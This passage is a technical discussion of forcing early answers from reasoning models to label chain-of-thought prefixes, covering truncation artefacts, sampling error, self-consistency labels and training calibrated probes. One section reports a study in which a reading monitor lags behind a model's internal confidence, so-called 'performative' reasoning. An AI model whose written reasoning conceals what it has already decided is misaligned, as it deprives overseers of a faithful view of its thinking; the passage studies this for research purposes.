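Closing the thinking doesn't always stop the reasoning, because a model can keep working through the problem in its answer. The label then measures a mix of whether the model could already answer and whether it would succeed with more reasoning. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues trimmed answers to 200 characters on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and Mo and colleagues allowed 32 tokens. Signs of the problem are reasoning steps in the answer text and accuracy that rises when the limit is raised. If the limit is too strict, it may cut off the answer itself when a model begins by restating the question. The grading instructions that Wu and colleagues used count an incomplete attempt as wrong.

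Cutting a chain in the middle of a calculation can make the model answer with an intermediate result, as may have happened in Wang and Zhu's nested calculation. One sign is that the forced answer matches a number the chain has just computed. Another is a label that drops sharply at one cut and recovers at the next. Moving cuts to the ends of sentences helps prevent this. However, if the deployed system will also stop in mid-sentence, the low label is accurate and should stay.

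Some forced answers are wrong only because of their format. In a preliminary test with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, Mo and colleagues had two annotators examine all 134 cases in which successive forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. In 18.7% of cases, the wrong answer was an artefact of the output format. In 56.7%, the model had not yet settled on an answer, and it had settled on a wrong one in only 24.6%. Since the cases were all selected for being wrong, these figures don't show how common format errors are among all forced answers.

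If the grading program counts answers it can't read as wrong, and these become rarer along the chain, answerability will seem to rise faster than it does. A researcher can detect this problem by counting the unreadable answers at each truncation point. More flexible grading can also help. Feng and colleagues added patterns to their answer reader because some smaller models ignored the required format. For questions with free-text answers, a language model can judge whether phrases such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" mean the same thing.

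Long answers are harder to handle. A box suits a number or a letter, but a computer program may need hundreds of tokens, and the model makes many decisions while writing it, so no length limit can cleanly separate the answer from further reasoning. The problem is milder in *ETA*, where the forced answers are commands to software tools and can each be up to 160 tokens long. *ETA* also sends a separate one-token request to predict whether the model would use a tool at all, because the stem for a forced answer already opens a command.

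For code, one option is to close the thinking, let the model write the whole program, and run it against tests. The label then also reflects any reasoning the model does while writing the program. This is appropriate if the deployed system will also ask for a full program when it stops the thinking, but would be wrong if it extracts a short answer, since in *VERS* short extracted answers were less accurate than written-out answers from the same stopping point.

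Finally, the forced prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training, where thinking normally ends when the model has finished. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning Theater* that this may be why forced answers did worse relative to a probe in smaller models than in larger ones. They also left the smaller models out of their tests on the hardest questions because of "answer choice collapse", in which a model falls back on particular options whatever the question. A strong preference for one letter across many unrelated questions is a sign of this collapse.

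A more general check is to force an answer at the end of a completed chain. If these forced answers are correct less often than the model's ordinary answers, the template is causing the drop, because the model has already finished thinking. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* uses the same stem to elicit early and final answers, so any difference between them comes from the amount of thinking.

### What forced answers reveal

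On some tasks, a model gives much the same answer without thinking. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) cut the chain at zero tokens by giving a 32-billion-parameter model, trained to forecast news events, an empty thinking block and making it answer at once. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two other sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 percentage points. When the leading forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%.

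Sarfati and colleagues conclude that most forecasts are fixed before reasoning begins. Matching answers are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the reasoning could reach the same answer independently from the same evidence. The task also requires less reasoning than a mathematics problem would, because the prompts include news articles that sometimes contain the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family answered 86–94% of questions correctly when the answer appeared in the articles, and 26–33% when it didn't.

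Boppana and colleagues compared easy and hard questions directly. They cut chains from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at paragraph breaks and calculated forced answers from the probabilities the model gave to the four options. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers often matched the model's eventual answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, they began near chance and improved gradually. In the truncation procedure, recall questions would therefore tend to produce labels that change little along the chain, while harder questions would provide more examples of answerability rising. (The study counted matches with the model's own final answer, so a match could still be wrong.)

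A second language model also read each prefix and identified the answer the text indicated, if any. On MMLU-Redux, this monitor identified the answer much later than forced answering did. The difference was measured by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap in slope was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed less, with gaps of 0.334 and 0.185.

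They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal it. The gap is weaker evidence for this than the term suggests. The monitor could reply "N/A", which was meant to stop it from answering from its own knowledge, so it was bound to score poorly until the chain mentioned an answer. A large early gap shows that the model can answer a recall question without the rest of its chain, but not that it had finished considering the question.

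Forced answers usually converge as the chain goes on, but they don't always converge on the truth. Feng and colleagues cut chains at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, sampled eight answers at each point, and measured how widely the answers varied with their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a) \log \hat{p}(a),$$

where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of the eight samples that gave answer $a$. Entropy is 0 if all eight agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, and 2.08 if all eight differ. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, entropy fell along the chain in much the same way at every level of difficulty, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

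Agreement between forced answers is a poor substitute for an answer key when producing labels. In one chain that Mo and colleagues examined, the forced answer was 37 at ten consecutive cuts before the model reached the correct answer, 46. A predictor trained on agreement would learn to be confident at those ten cuts, whereas one trained on correctness would learn not to be.

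## Estimating correctness by repeated sampling

The label for a prefix is the share of its forced answers that are correct. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are $K$ forced answers sampled from one prefix and $a^*$ is the answer in the key, the label is

$$Y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*],$$

where each term is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the prefix has answerability $p$. Each term equals 1 with probability $p$, so $Y$ averages $p$ over many repetitions for any $K$, which makes it an unbiased estimate of $p$. Each term has variance $p(1-p)$, and the answers are independent given the prefix, so $Y$ has variance $p(1-p)/K$. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the label $Y$ and $p$.

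| Forced answers per prefix ($K$) | Standard error at $p = 0.5$ | Standard error at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |

Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Wang and colleagues sample four per prefix during training, which leaves each label very rough. Take a 4,000-token chain with four forced answers at each of four cuts:

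| Tokens of thinking kept | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forced answers | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Label | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 95% confidence interval for answerability | 0–0.60 | 0.01–0.81 | 0.19–0.99 | 0.40–1 |

The model may have had some chance of answering correctly at 1,000 tokens, despite the label of 0. With an answerability of 0.4, it would get all four answers wrong 13% of the time.

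Rough labels can still train a good predictor because it learns from thousands of them and their errors average out. Precise estimates for a single prefix take many more samples, so some studies of full continuations draw more, such as the 16 per prefix in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026). Du and colleagues used 50, but testing each step separately for a change in the success rate still produced many false alarms over hundreds of steps. They therefore pooled neighbouring steps and looked for jumps between stretches with a steady rate.

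### The cost of rounding the label

Errors average out only if the label remains a share. Suppose a researcher converts it to a hard label, 1 if at least half of the four answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A prefix with an answerability of 0.4 should get a 0, but the chance of two or more correct answers is

$$1 - 0.6^4 - 4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.52.$$

More than half of such prefixes would get the wrong label. The same calculation for other prefixes gives:

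| True answerability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hard label of 1 | 18% | 52% | 69% | 82% | 97% |

A predictor trained on these hard labels would learn the values in the bottom row instead of those in the top row, and more training data would not correct this. The predictor would be overconfident on every prefix in the table except those at 0.2.

Ties cause part of the problem, since two correct answers out of four count as a success. With three answers per prefix, the error at 0.4 would be 35%, lower than with four. The error falls to 28% with 16 answers and about 7% with 64. Wang and colleagues apply this cut-off when they sort prefixes for their reward, but they train their probe on the unrounded share of correct answers.

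Other quantities computed from the samples can also be biased. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) notes this bias in entropy estimates. When two answers are equally likely, the entropy estimated from four samples averages 0.54 nats instead of the true 0.69, because a small sample often contains more of one answer than the other.

On multiple-choice questions, one can avoid sampling error by reading the model's probabilities for the option letters from a single pass, as *STEP* (2026) does.

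### More prefixes or more answers per prefix

With a fixed budget, a researcher can label many prefixes roughly or fewer prefixes precisely. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average answerability of a group of prefixes, such as those to which a predictor gives about 70% confidence. Two things make the average label uncertain. The prefixes differ in true answerability, with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and sampling adds noise, with average variance $\sigma_w^2 = E[p(1-p)]$ for a single answer. With $n$ independent prefixes and $K$ answers for each, the variance of the average label is

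$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, with questions in place of prefixes. It shows that sampling more answers per question helps little once $\sigma_w^2/K$ is much smaller than $\sigma_b^2$, because nearly all the remaining variance is between questions.

The best $K$ also depends on costs. If each prefix costs $c_p$ to obtain and each forced answer costs $c_a$, the total is $n(c_p + Kc_a)$. For a fixed total, $n$ is inversely proportional to the cost per prefix, so the best $K$ minimises the product

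$$\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)(c_p + Kc_a) = \sigma_b^2c_p + \sigma_w^2c_a + K\sigma_b^2c_a + \frac{\sigma_w^2c_p}{K}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. One rises with $K$, the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the standard result for two-stage sampling:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a} \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

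More answers per prefix are worthwhile when prefixes are expensive or when they differ little from one another. If answerability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$, so the second ratio is 2. Suppose also that a forced answer takes 20 tokens. The best $K$ then depends on how the researcher obtains the prefixes:

| Source of each prefix | Cost of the prefix in tokens | Best $K$ |
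|---|---|---|
| A new 4,000-token chain, cut once | 4,000 | 20 |
| A new 4,000-token chain, cut four times | 1,000 | 10 |
| An existing chain that the model must read again up to the cut | 2,500 on average | 16 |
| An existing chain whose internal computations are still stored | About 0 | 1 |

The exact number of answers, $K$, matters little near the optimum. With a million tokens and one cut per new chain, the standard error of the average is 0.032 at $K=1$, 0.023 at $K=4$, 0.020 at $K=16$ and 0.021 at $K=64$, so four answers are enough for most of the possible reduction.

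In the example chain, the 16 forced answers would take 320 tokens, or 8% of the 4,000 in the chain. If the software doesn't store the model's internal computations, the model must also reread each prefix, which adds 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 tokens. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, but reading is faster because the model can process many tokens at once. Wang and colleagues say forced answers take little computation but don't report how much they take relative to the chains.

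The model writes the chains during reinforcement learning anyway, so the last row of the table applies if their computations are stored. In that case, one answer at each of 16 cuts would train a predictor at least as well as four answers at each of four cuts. Wang and colleagues' reward depends on the labels of individual prefixes, which is a separate reason to use several answers per cut.

### Prefixes from the same chain

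The calculation assumed independent prefixes, but prefixes from one chain share a question and much of their text. If the model misreads the question in the first paragraph, every later prefix may contain the mistake. Du and colleagues found that success rates along a chain fit a pattern of level stretches separated by occasional jumps. They measured the success rates of continuations, but if answerability behaves similarly, sampling answers at two cuts in the same stretch is equivalent to sampling more answers at one cut.

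For $m$ prefixes per chain whose labels have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent prefixes per chain is

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Wang and colleagues trained their comparison probes on about 16 prefixes per chain. If the correlation between prefixes of the same chain were 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, those 16 would carry as much information as 1.6 independent prefixes, and the full set of 10,000 as much as about 1,000. Even these may be overestimates, since the chains came from only 80 problems and chains for the same problem are also alike. Adding new problems would provide more information than cutting the same chains at more points.

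Miller measured the effect of such clustering on real benchmarks. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 percentage points after accounting for the clustering, but 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent. The correct error was about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

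Clustering helps in measuring change along a chain, because comparing labels from the same chain cancels out the difficulty of the question. Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions for the same reason. The comparison is still subject to sampling noise. If the true answerabilities in the example were 0.25 at 2,000 tokens and 0.75 at 3,000, the difference between the two labels would have a standard error of 0.31.

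### Temperature and grading errors

More samples reduce random error, but they can't correct a label that estimates the wrong probability. Temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, changes the probability being estimated. Suppose a one-token forced answer has only two candidates, and the correct one has a probability of 0.40 at temperature 1. Its probability is 0.38 at temperature 0.8, 0.34 at 0.6, and zero at 0, because the model then always picks the likelier answer. Wang and colleagues trained at 0.8 and evaluated at 0.6, which would change the probability only slightly in this example, but labels collected at temperature 0 would be badly wrong for a system that samples its answers.

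Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise. Suppose the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, every score becomes 0 or 1, which removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Average accuracy can also change. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%.

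Grading errors also bias the label. If the grader accepts a correct answer with probability $s$ and a wrong answer with probability $f$, the label averages

$$E[Y] = sp + f(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$, a prefix with an answerability of 0.9 gets an average label of 0.857. Using 64 answers instead of four would only give a more precise estimate of 0.857.

Grading errors often affect all the answers from a prefix at once. If the key is wrong, or the grader rejects a valid way of writing the right answer, a prefix that always leads to the right answer can get a label of 0. Lenient grading can make the label too high. For example, a rule that accepts an answer if either the answer or the key contains the other would accept "America" when the key has "South America". Du and colleagues compared the official score of each finished response with the scores of repeated completions and excluded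 responses where the two differed. This removed 1–2% of responses written with thinking turned off in their main analysis, and 0.3% of those written with it on.

### Labels without an answer key

Many questions that users ask have no answer key. One can instead count how often a model's answers agree with each other, which is called self-consistency. Suppose a model has given answer $a$ to question $q$. The self-consistency of $a$ is the probability that another answer $A'$, sampled independently, means the same thing:

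$$S = P(A' \equiv a \mid q).$$

Most studies that estimate correctness by repeated sampling use complete responses. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) instead cuts each chain of thought partway, lets the model finish it again, and checks whether the original answer reappears. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones.

Sampling many answers to every user's question takes a lot of compute, so some methods measure agreement between answers only during training. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, sampled 32 responses per training question and asked the model whether each was correct. They weighted each response by the model's probability of replying "Yes", and labelled each answer with its share of the total weight. If three responses give answer A with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one gives B with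 a weight of 0.4, the label for A is 2.4/2.8 = 0.86, compared with 0.75 from a plain count. They then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples so that its probability of "Yes" would match these labels.

Across three models and six datasets, ECE fell in all 18 comparisons and AUROC rose in 13. Some of the largest gains came where calibration had been very poor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 89% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K but had an ECE of 0.874 on them before training, so it must have given "Yes" a very low probability for most of its correct answers. Training reduced the ECE to 0.169. The one reasoning model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, improved little on GSM8K. Its ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.400, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before (AUROC fell from 0.643 to 0.556).

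*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer samples. It draws two responses to each question and records 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. For a given first answer, the expected value of this record is $S$, just as the expected value of a single forced answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, is answerability. A single comparison provides little information about its question, but a predictor can learn from many comparisons.

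The method uses 400 questions per dataset. It trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) on half of them to predict agreement from the model's hidden state at the end of the first response. It then uses the other half to correct the classifier's scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. If the agreement records, sorted by score, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order, so isotonic regression averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The trained system needs only one response to a new question.

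The results below average 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, half mathematics and half question answering (QA).

| Method | ECE, maths | ECE, QA | Brier score, all | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Predictor trained on 2 responses per question | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
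| Predictor trained on 5 responses per question | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 samples when answering | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same predictor, trained with an answer key | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Two responses were enough for calibration. Using five responses only for the classifier improved AUROC slightly but raised the total from 800 to 1,400 responses. Agreement among 100 samples separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so a predictor that uses one response loses much of the information in repeated sampling.

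Zollo and colleagues also report that their method with 800 responses had a lower ECE than regression on more precise agreement rates with ten times as many responses. But the regression models had no separate correction step, which weakens the evidence for using few samples. Without that step, their classifier had about twice the calibration error. When they gave both approaches the same correction, the classifier still had a better AUROC with up to ten responses per question.

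For each confidence level $C$, their analysis separates the calibration error into two parts. With $Z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$|E[Z \mid C] - C| \le |E[S \mid C] - C| + |E[Z - S \mid C]|.$$

The first part on the right is the error in predicting agreement. They prove that, on average, it shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, though too slowly for the bound to be informative with a few hundred questions. The second part is the gap between agreement and correctness, which unlabelled data cannot reduce. In the table, this gap appears small in mathematics, where using an answer key lowered ECE only from 0.046 to 0.038, and larger in QA, where it roughly halved ECE. If a researcher can obtain answers for a few hundred questions, it is worth using them.

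### Errors that the model repeats

In the example chain, one of the four forced answers at 2,000 tokens was correct. If the other three were the same wrong answer, that answer would have an agreement of 0.75, the same as the correct answer at 3,000 tokens. Labels based on the answer key are 0.25 at 2,000 tokens and 0.75 at 3,000. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, its agreement label is 1 no matter how many samples one draws.

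In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors on two sets of factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. These were ordinary instruction-following models, so the rates may differ in reasoning models.

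A score based on the variety of sampled answers separated correct answers from inconsistent errors well, with AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, where all the samples give the same wrong answer, AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, close to chance or worse. The test's design ensures a poor result, because it compares errors selected for complete agreement with correct answers that sometimes vary. The test doesn't measure how often agreement fails overall, but it shows that agreement can't be used to detect these errors.

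The model's hidden states do contain some information that helps distinguish self-consistent errors from correct answers. Probes trained on correct and incorrect answers from the same dataset had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 on these errors. A probe trained on agreement labels can't learn to use this information, because the labels are the same for self-consistent errors and consistently correct answers.

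A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answers to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. Combining the two probes improved AUROC on self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. But both probes were trained with an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that agreement between different models would be a good enough label by itself.

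## Training a probe on soft labels

A probe turns the model's hidden state at a truncation point into an estimate of answerability. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained, this hidden state, $x$, is a list of 3,584 numbers. The probe combines them into a single number $u$, the logit, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

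A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. Training compares $C$ with the label $Y$, the share of forced answers that were correct. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[Y \log C + (1-Y)\log(1-C)\right].$$

The formula works unchanged with a soft label such as 0.25. Both of its terms remain, whereas a hard label makes one of them zero.

### What the probe learns

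Training changes the probe's weights according to the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in the logit. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{du} = \frac{dL}{dC} \times \frac{dC}{du} = \frac{C-Y}{C(1-C)} \times C(1-C) = C - Y.$$

The gradient is the prediction minus the label. If the probe outputs 0.20 and the label is 0.25, the gradient is −0.05, so training raises the logit slightly.

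Prefixes with the same hidden state can have different labels, because the labels come from a few random samples. The probe must give all these prefixes the same output. Its average gradient is zero when

$$C = E[Y \mid x],$$

the mean label among prefixes with that hidden state. This is the minimum, because the second derivative of the loss, $C(1-C)$, is always positive. Since each label is an unbiased estimate of its prefix's answerability, the mean label equals the mean answerability. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, cross-entropy therefore produces calibrated estimates for prefixes like those in the training data.

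The loss also splits into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-Y\log Y - (1-Y)\log(1-Y)}_{\text{entropy of the label}} + \underbrace{Y\log\frac{Y}{C} + (1-Y)\log\frac{1-Y}{1-C}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The entropy depends only on the label, so the probe can't reduce it. The divergence is zero when $C = Y$ and positive otherwise. For $Y = 0.25$ and $C = 0.20$, the loss is 0.25 × 1.609 + 0.75 × 0.223 = 0.570. Of this, 0.562 is entropy and 0.007 is divergence.

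Suppose that a probe gives these outputs for the example chain of 4,000 tokens:

| Tokens of thinking kept | Label $Y$ | Output $C$ | Gradient | Loss | Entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.612 | 0.562 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.105 | 0 |

The output at 2,000 tokens is the closest to its label but has the second-highest loss. To compare losses across datasets with different labels, one should first subtract the labels' entropy.

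Even a perfect probe would have some divergence from the labels, because it can't predict their sampling noise. If a prefix has an answerability of 0.25, the labels from four forced answers have an average entropy of 0.41. A probe that correctly outputs 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.56, and the difference of 0.15 is the divergence caused by noise. If the training loss falls well below a perfect probe's expected loss, the probe is memorising individual labels.

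### Why hard labels have the same target

A researcher could instead sample one forced answer per prefix, which gives a hard label. The expected gradient is the same as with a soft label, $C - p$, where $p$ is the prefix's answerability. At $p = 0.25$ and $C = 0.20$, a hard label gives a gradient of +0.20 three times out of four and −0.80 the rest of the time, which averages −0.05.

Soft labels therefore reduce the noise in training without changing what the probe learns to predict. In this example, the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.43 with one answer and 0.22 with four. Treating the four answers as four separate training examples with hard labels would even give the same average gradient as the soft label, because the average of $C - y$ over the four answers is $C - Y$. (This doesn't apply to a share rounded to 0 or 1, which biases the target.)

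The choice of which answer to grade matters more because it changes the target. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave every prefix of a chain the same hard label, based on whether the chain's final answer was correct. They prove that the best possible probe then outputs the average continuation success of all prefixes with the same hidden states. This average matches each prefix's own continuation success only if the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome.

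Their labels need no extra sampling, but all the prefixes in a chain get their label from one final answer, so they share its sampling error. If a chain with a continuation success of 0.8 ends in a wrong answer, each of its 16 prefixes gets a label of 0. Forced answers sampled separately at each cut don't share their sampling error.

### Squared error and class weights

Squared error, $(C-Y)^2$, and cross-entropy are both minimised by predicting the mean label, so either loss can produce a calibrated probe. They differ in how strongly they correct large errors, because the gradient of squared error with respect to the logit, $2(C-Y)C(1-C)$, becomes tiny when the probe is confident. If the probe outputs 0.01 for a prefix whose label is 1, the gradient is −0.99 with cross-entropy and −0.02 with squared error. Cross-entropy therefore corrects confident mistakes faster, but it also makes the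 probe more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. The choice may matter little in practice, since Subhnil and colleagues found similar AUROC and calibration with both losses.

Predicting the median label, rather than the mean, minimises absolute error. Suppose nine out of ten similar prefixes have a label of 0 and the tenth has a label of 1. A calibrated probe outputs 0.1 for all ten and has a mean absolute error of 0.18, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 0.10. Subhnil and colleagues found that a probe trained on the success rates of continuations had a larger mean absolute error than always predicting 0, and concluded that it didn't estimate the rates accurately. However, when most rates are near zero, even a calibrated probe can have a larger error than always predicting 0.

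Giving correct and incorrect examples different weights also changes the target. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did this because most answers in their training data were correct. If correct examples have weight $v$ and the true probability is $m$, the best output is

$$C = \frac{vm}{vm + 1 - m}.$$

For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, their settings imply a weight of about 0.60, so a prefix with a true probability of 0.50 should get an output of 0.375. That probe's measured ECE was still only 0.03, so the shift must have been small on most of the test data or offset by other errors. Weighting doesn't change how a perfect probe ranks its answers, so the shift can't be detected with AUROC. To get calibrated probabilities, one can leave out the weights or invert the formula afterwards.

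### Other kinds of soft label

Two other methods also produce labels between 0 and 1, but the numbers have different meanings. Label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, moves every hard label the same distance towards 0.5, for example from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05, regardless of how difficult the question is. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would output 0.941 for prefixes with an answerability of 0.99, and more data would not remove this bias.

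Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, derived each answer's soft label from the accuracy of answers with similar estimated confidence. They sampled four answers to each training question from Llama 2, an ordinary language model, and graded them. They then divided the answers into several parts and estimated the confidence of the answers in each part with a classifier trained on the other parts. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and labeled each answer with the accuracy of its bin. If 62% of the answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, every answer in that bin would get a label of 0.62, including the wrong ones.

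These labels lowered average ECE on five question-answering datasets from 0.080 to 0.054, but improved the Brier score only from 0.177 to 0.172. This is plausible because such labels correct the first classifiers' confidence levels but can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a bin. Forced answers can provide that information because they measure each prefix separately.

Liu and colleagues argue that hard labels cause poor calibration by pushing a classifier towards extreme outputs. But hard labels and unbiased soft labels train a classifier towards the same probabilities, so the target can't be the cause. With little data, however, a classifier can memorise individual hard labels and become too confident. Soft labels improved results most on TruthfulQA, which had the fewest training questions (397), but least on the second-smallest dataset, so a shortage of data doesn't fully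 explain the results.

### The probe and its training data

Wang and colleagues' probe is a small two-layer network that takes the hidden state from the model's final layer at each cut as input. They train it on the four-answer soft labels and update it alongside the model during reinforcement learning. Each update to the model changes its hidden states and its chance of answering correctly, so a probe trained only at the start would gradually become outdated.

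The gradient of the probe's loss updates only the probe's weights. If it also flowed into the model, training would alter the model's hidden states to make correctness easier to predict, which might interfere with the computations that produce the answer. The probe's outputs still influence the model through a separate reward for confidence.

Wang and colleagues fitted probes for the original model and the GRPO model afterwards, using about 10,000 prefixes from 80 problems for each model. They trained on 80% of the prefixes for up to 100 steps and used the other 20% for validation, ending training early if the validation results stopped improving.

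The probe trained during reinforcement learning probably saw far more problems. It trained for 600 steps, or about 2.5 passes through the data. If each step used 32 problems, as seems likely, the data contained about 7,700 problems. A probe trained on that many should work better on new problems than one trained on 80, so some of the method's advantage in ECE over the original model and the GRPO model may come from the probe's larger training set. The comparison between those two models is fairer because their probes had the same amount of data.

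### Splitting the data by problem

Wang and colleagues don't say whether their 80:20 split kept all the prefixes from each problem together. If they split the prefixes at random, nearly every problem would appear in both the training and validation sets, because each problem contributes about 125 prefixes. The hidden state contains a lot of information about the problem, so a probe could learn that prefixes about a particular triangle usually have high labels. It would then do well on the validation set without learning anything that works on a new problem.

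Besides affecting the reported score, such a leak would let training run too long before early stopping ended it, because memorising problems keeps improving the validation results. If a researcher also used the validation set to correct the probe's confidence, the correction would be too small. The published ECE figures of Wang and colleagues come from separate benchmarks, so a leak would not make them look too good, but it could make the comparison probes worse than necessary.

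All the prefixes from all the chains for one problem must go on the same side of the split, since these chains share the problem's difficulty and often use the same method. Subhnil and colleagues split their training and validation data this way. With few problems, one can use cross-validation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the questions into five groups and tests the probe on each group after training it on the other four. With 80 problems, this would use all 80 for testing, instead of the 16 in a single held-out group.

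Zhang and colleagues used separate problems for their final test but split the rest of their data at random. Memorising problems therefore could not have inflated their test results, though it may have influenced their choice of settings.

### What earlier probes could predict

Zhang and colleagues showed that a probe can judge the answers a reasoning model reaches while it is still thinking. They divided chains of thought from six reasoning models into sections, each containing an intermediate answer, and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract and grade the answers. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model and dataset, using three mathematics datasets and one of logic puzzles. Each probe read the hidden state at the end of each section.

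They describe the probes' ECE as below 0.1, but their detailed results range from 0.01 to 0.14, with 18 of the 24 probes below 0.10. Most of the higher values are for AIME, whose test set had only 25 to 30 problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on the mathematics datasets and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. In 15 of the 24 cases, they selected a probe without a hidden layer, which suggests that a linear probe is often enough, although their procedure favoured small probes by choosing the smallest of the ten most accurate.

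Calibration transferred less well than ranking. A probe trained on MATH and tested on the harder AIME problems had an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28 instead of 0.10. A probe trained on easy problems may therefore need recalibration before it is used on hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe was right about 65% of the time after 10% of a section, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. These accuracies alone are weak evidence that the probe picked up information as the answer approached, because about 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so always predicting "correct" might do as well as the early probe. The probe's AUROC also rose towards the end of the section, which is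 better evidence. ECE was lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way through, while the Brier score kept improving until the end.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported an even earlier signal, after only four tokens of thinking. At that point, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether Qwen3-8B's final answer would be correct. He ran the model once on each of 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard, with a limit of 512 tokens. He concluded that the model assesses its own chance of success almost immediately.

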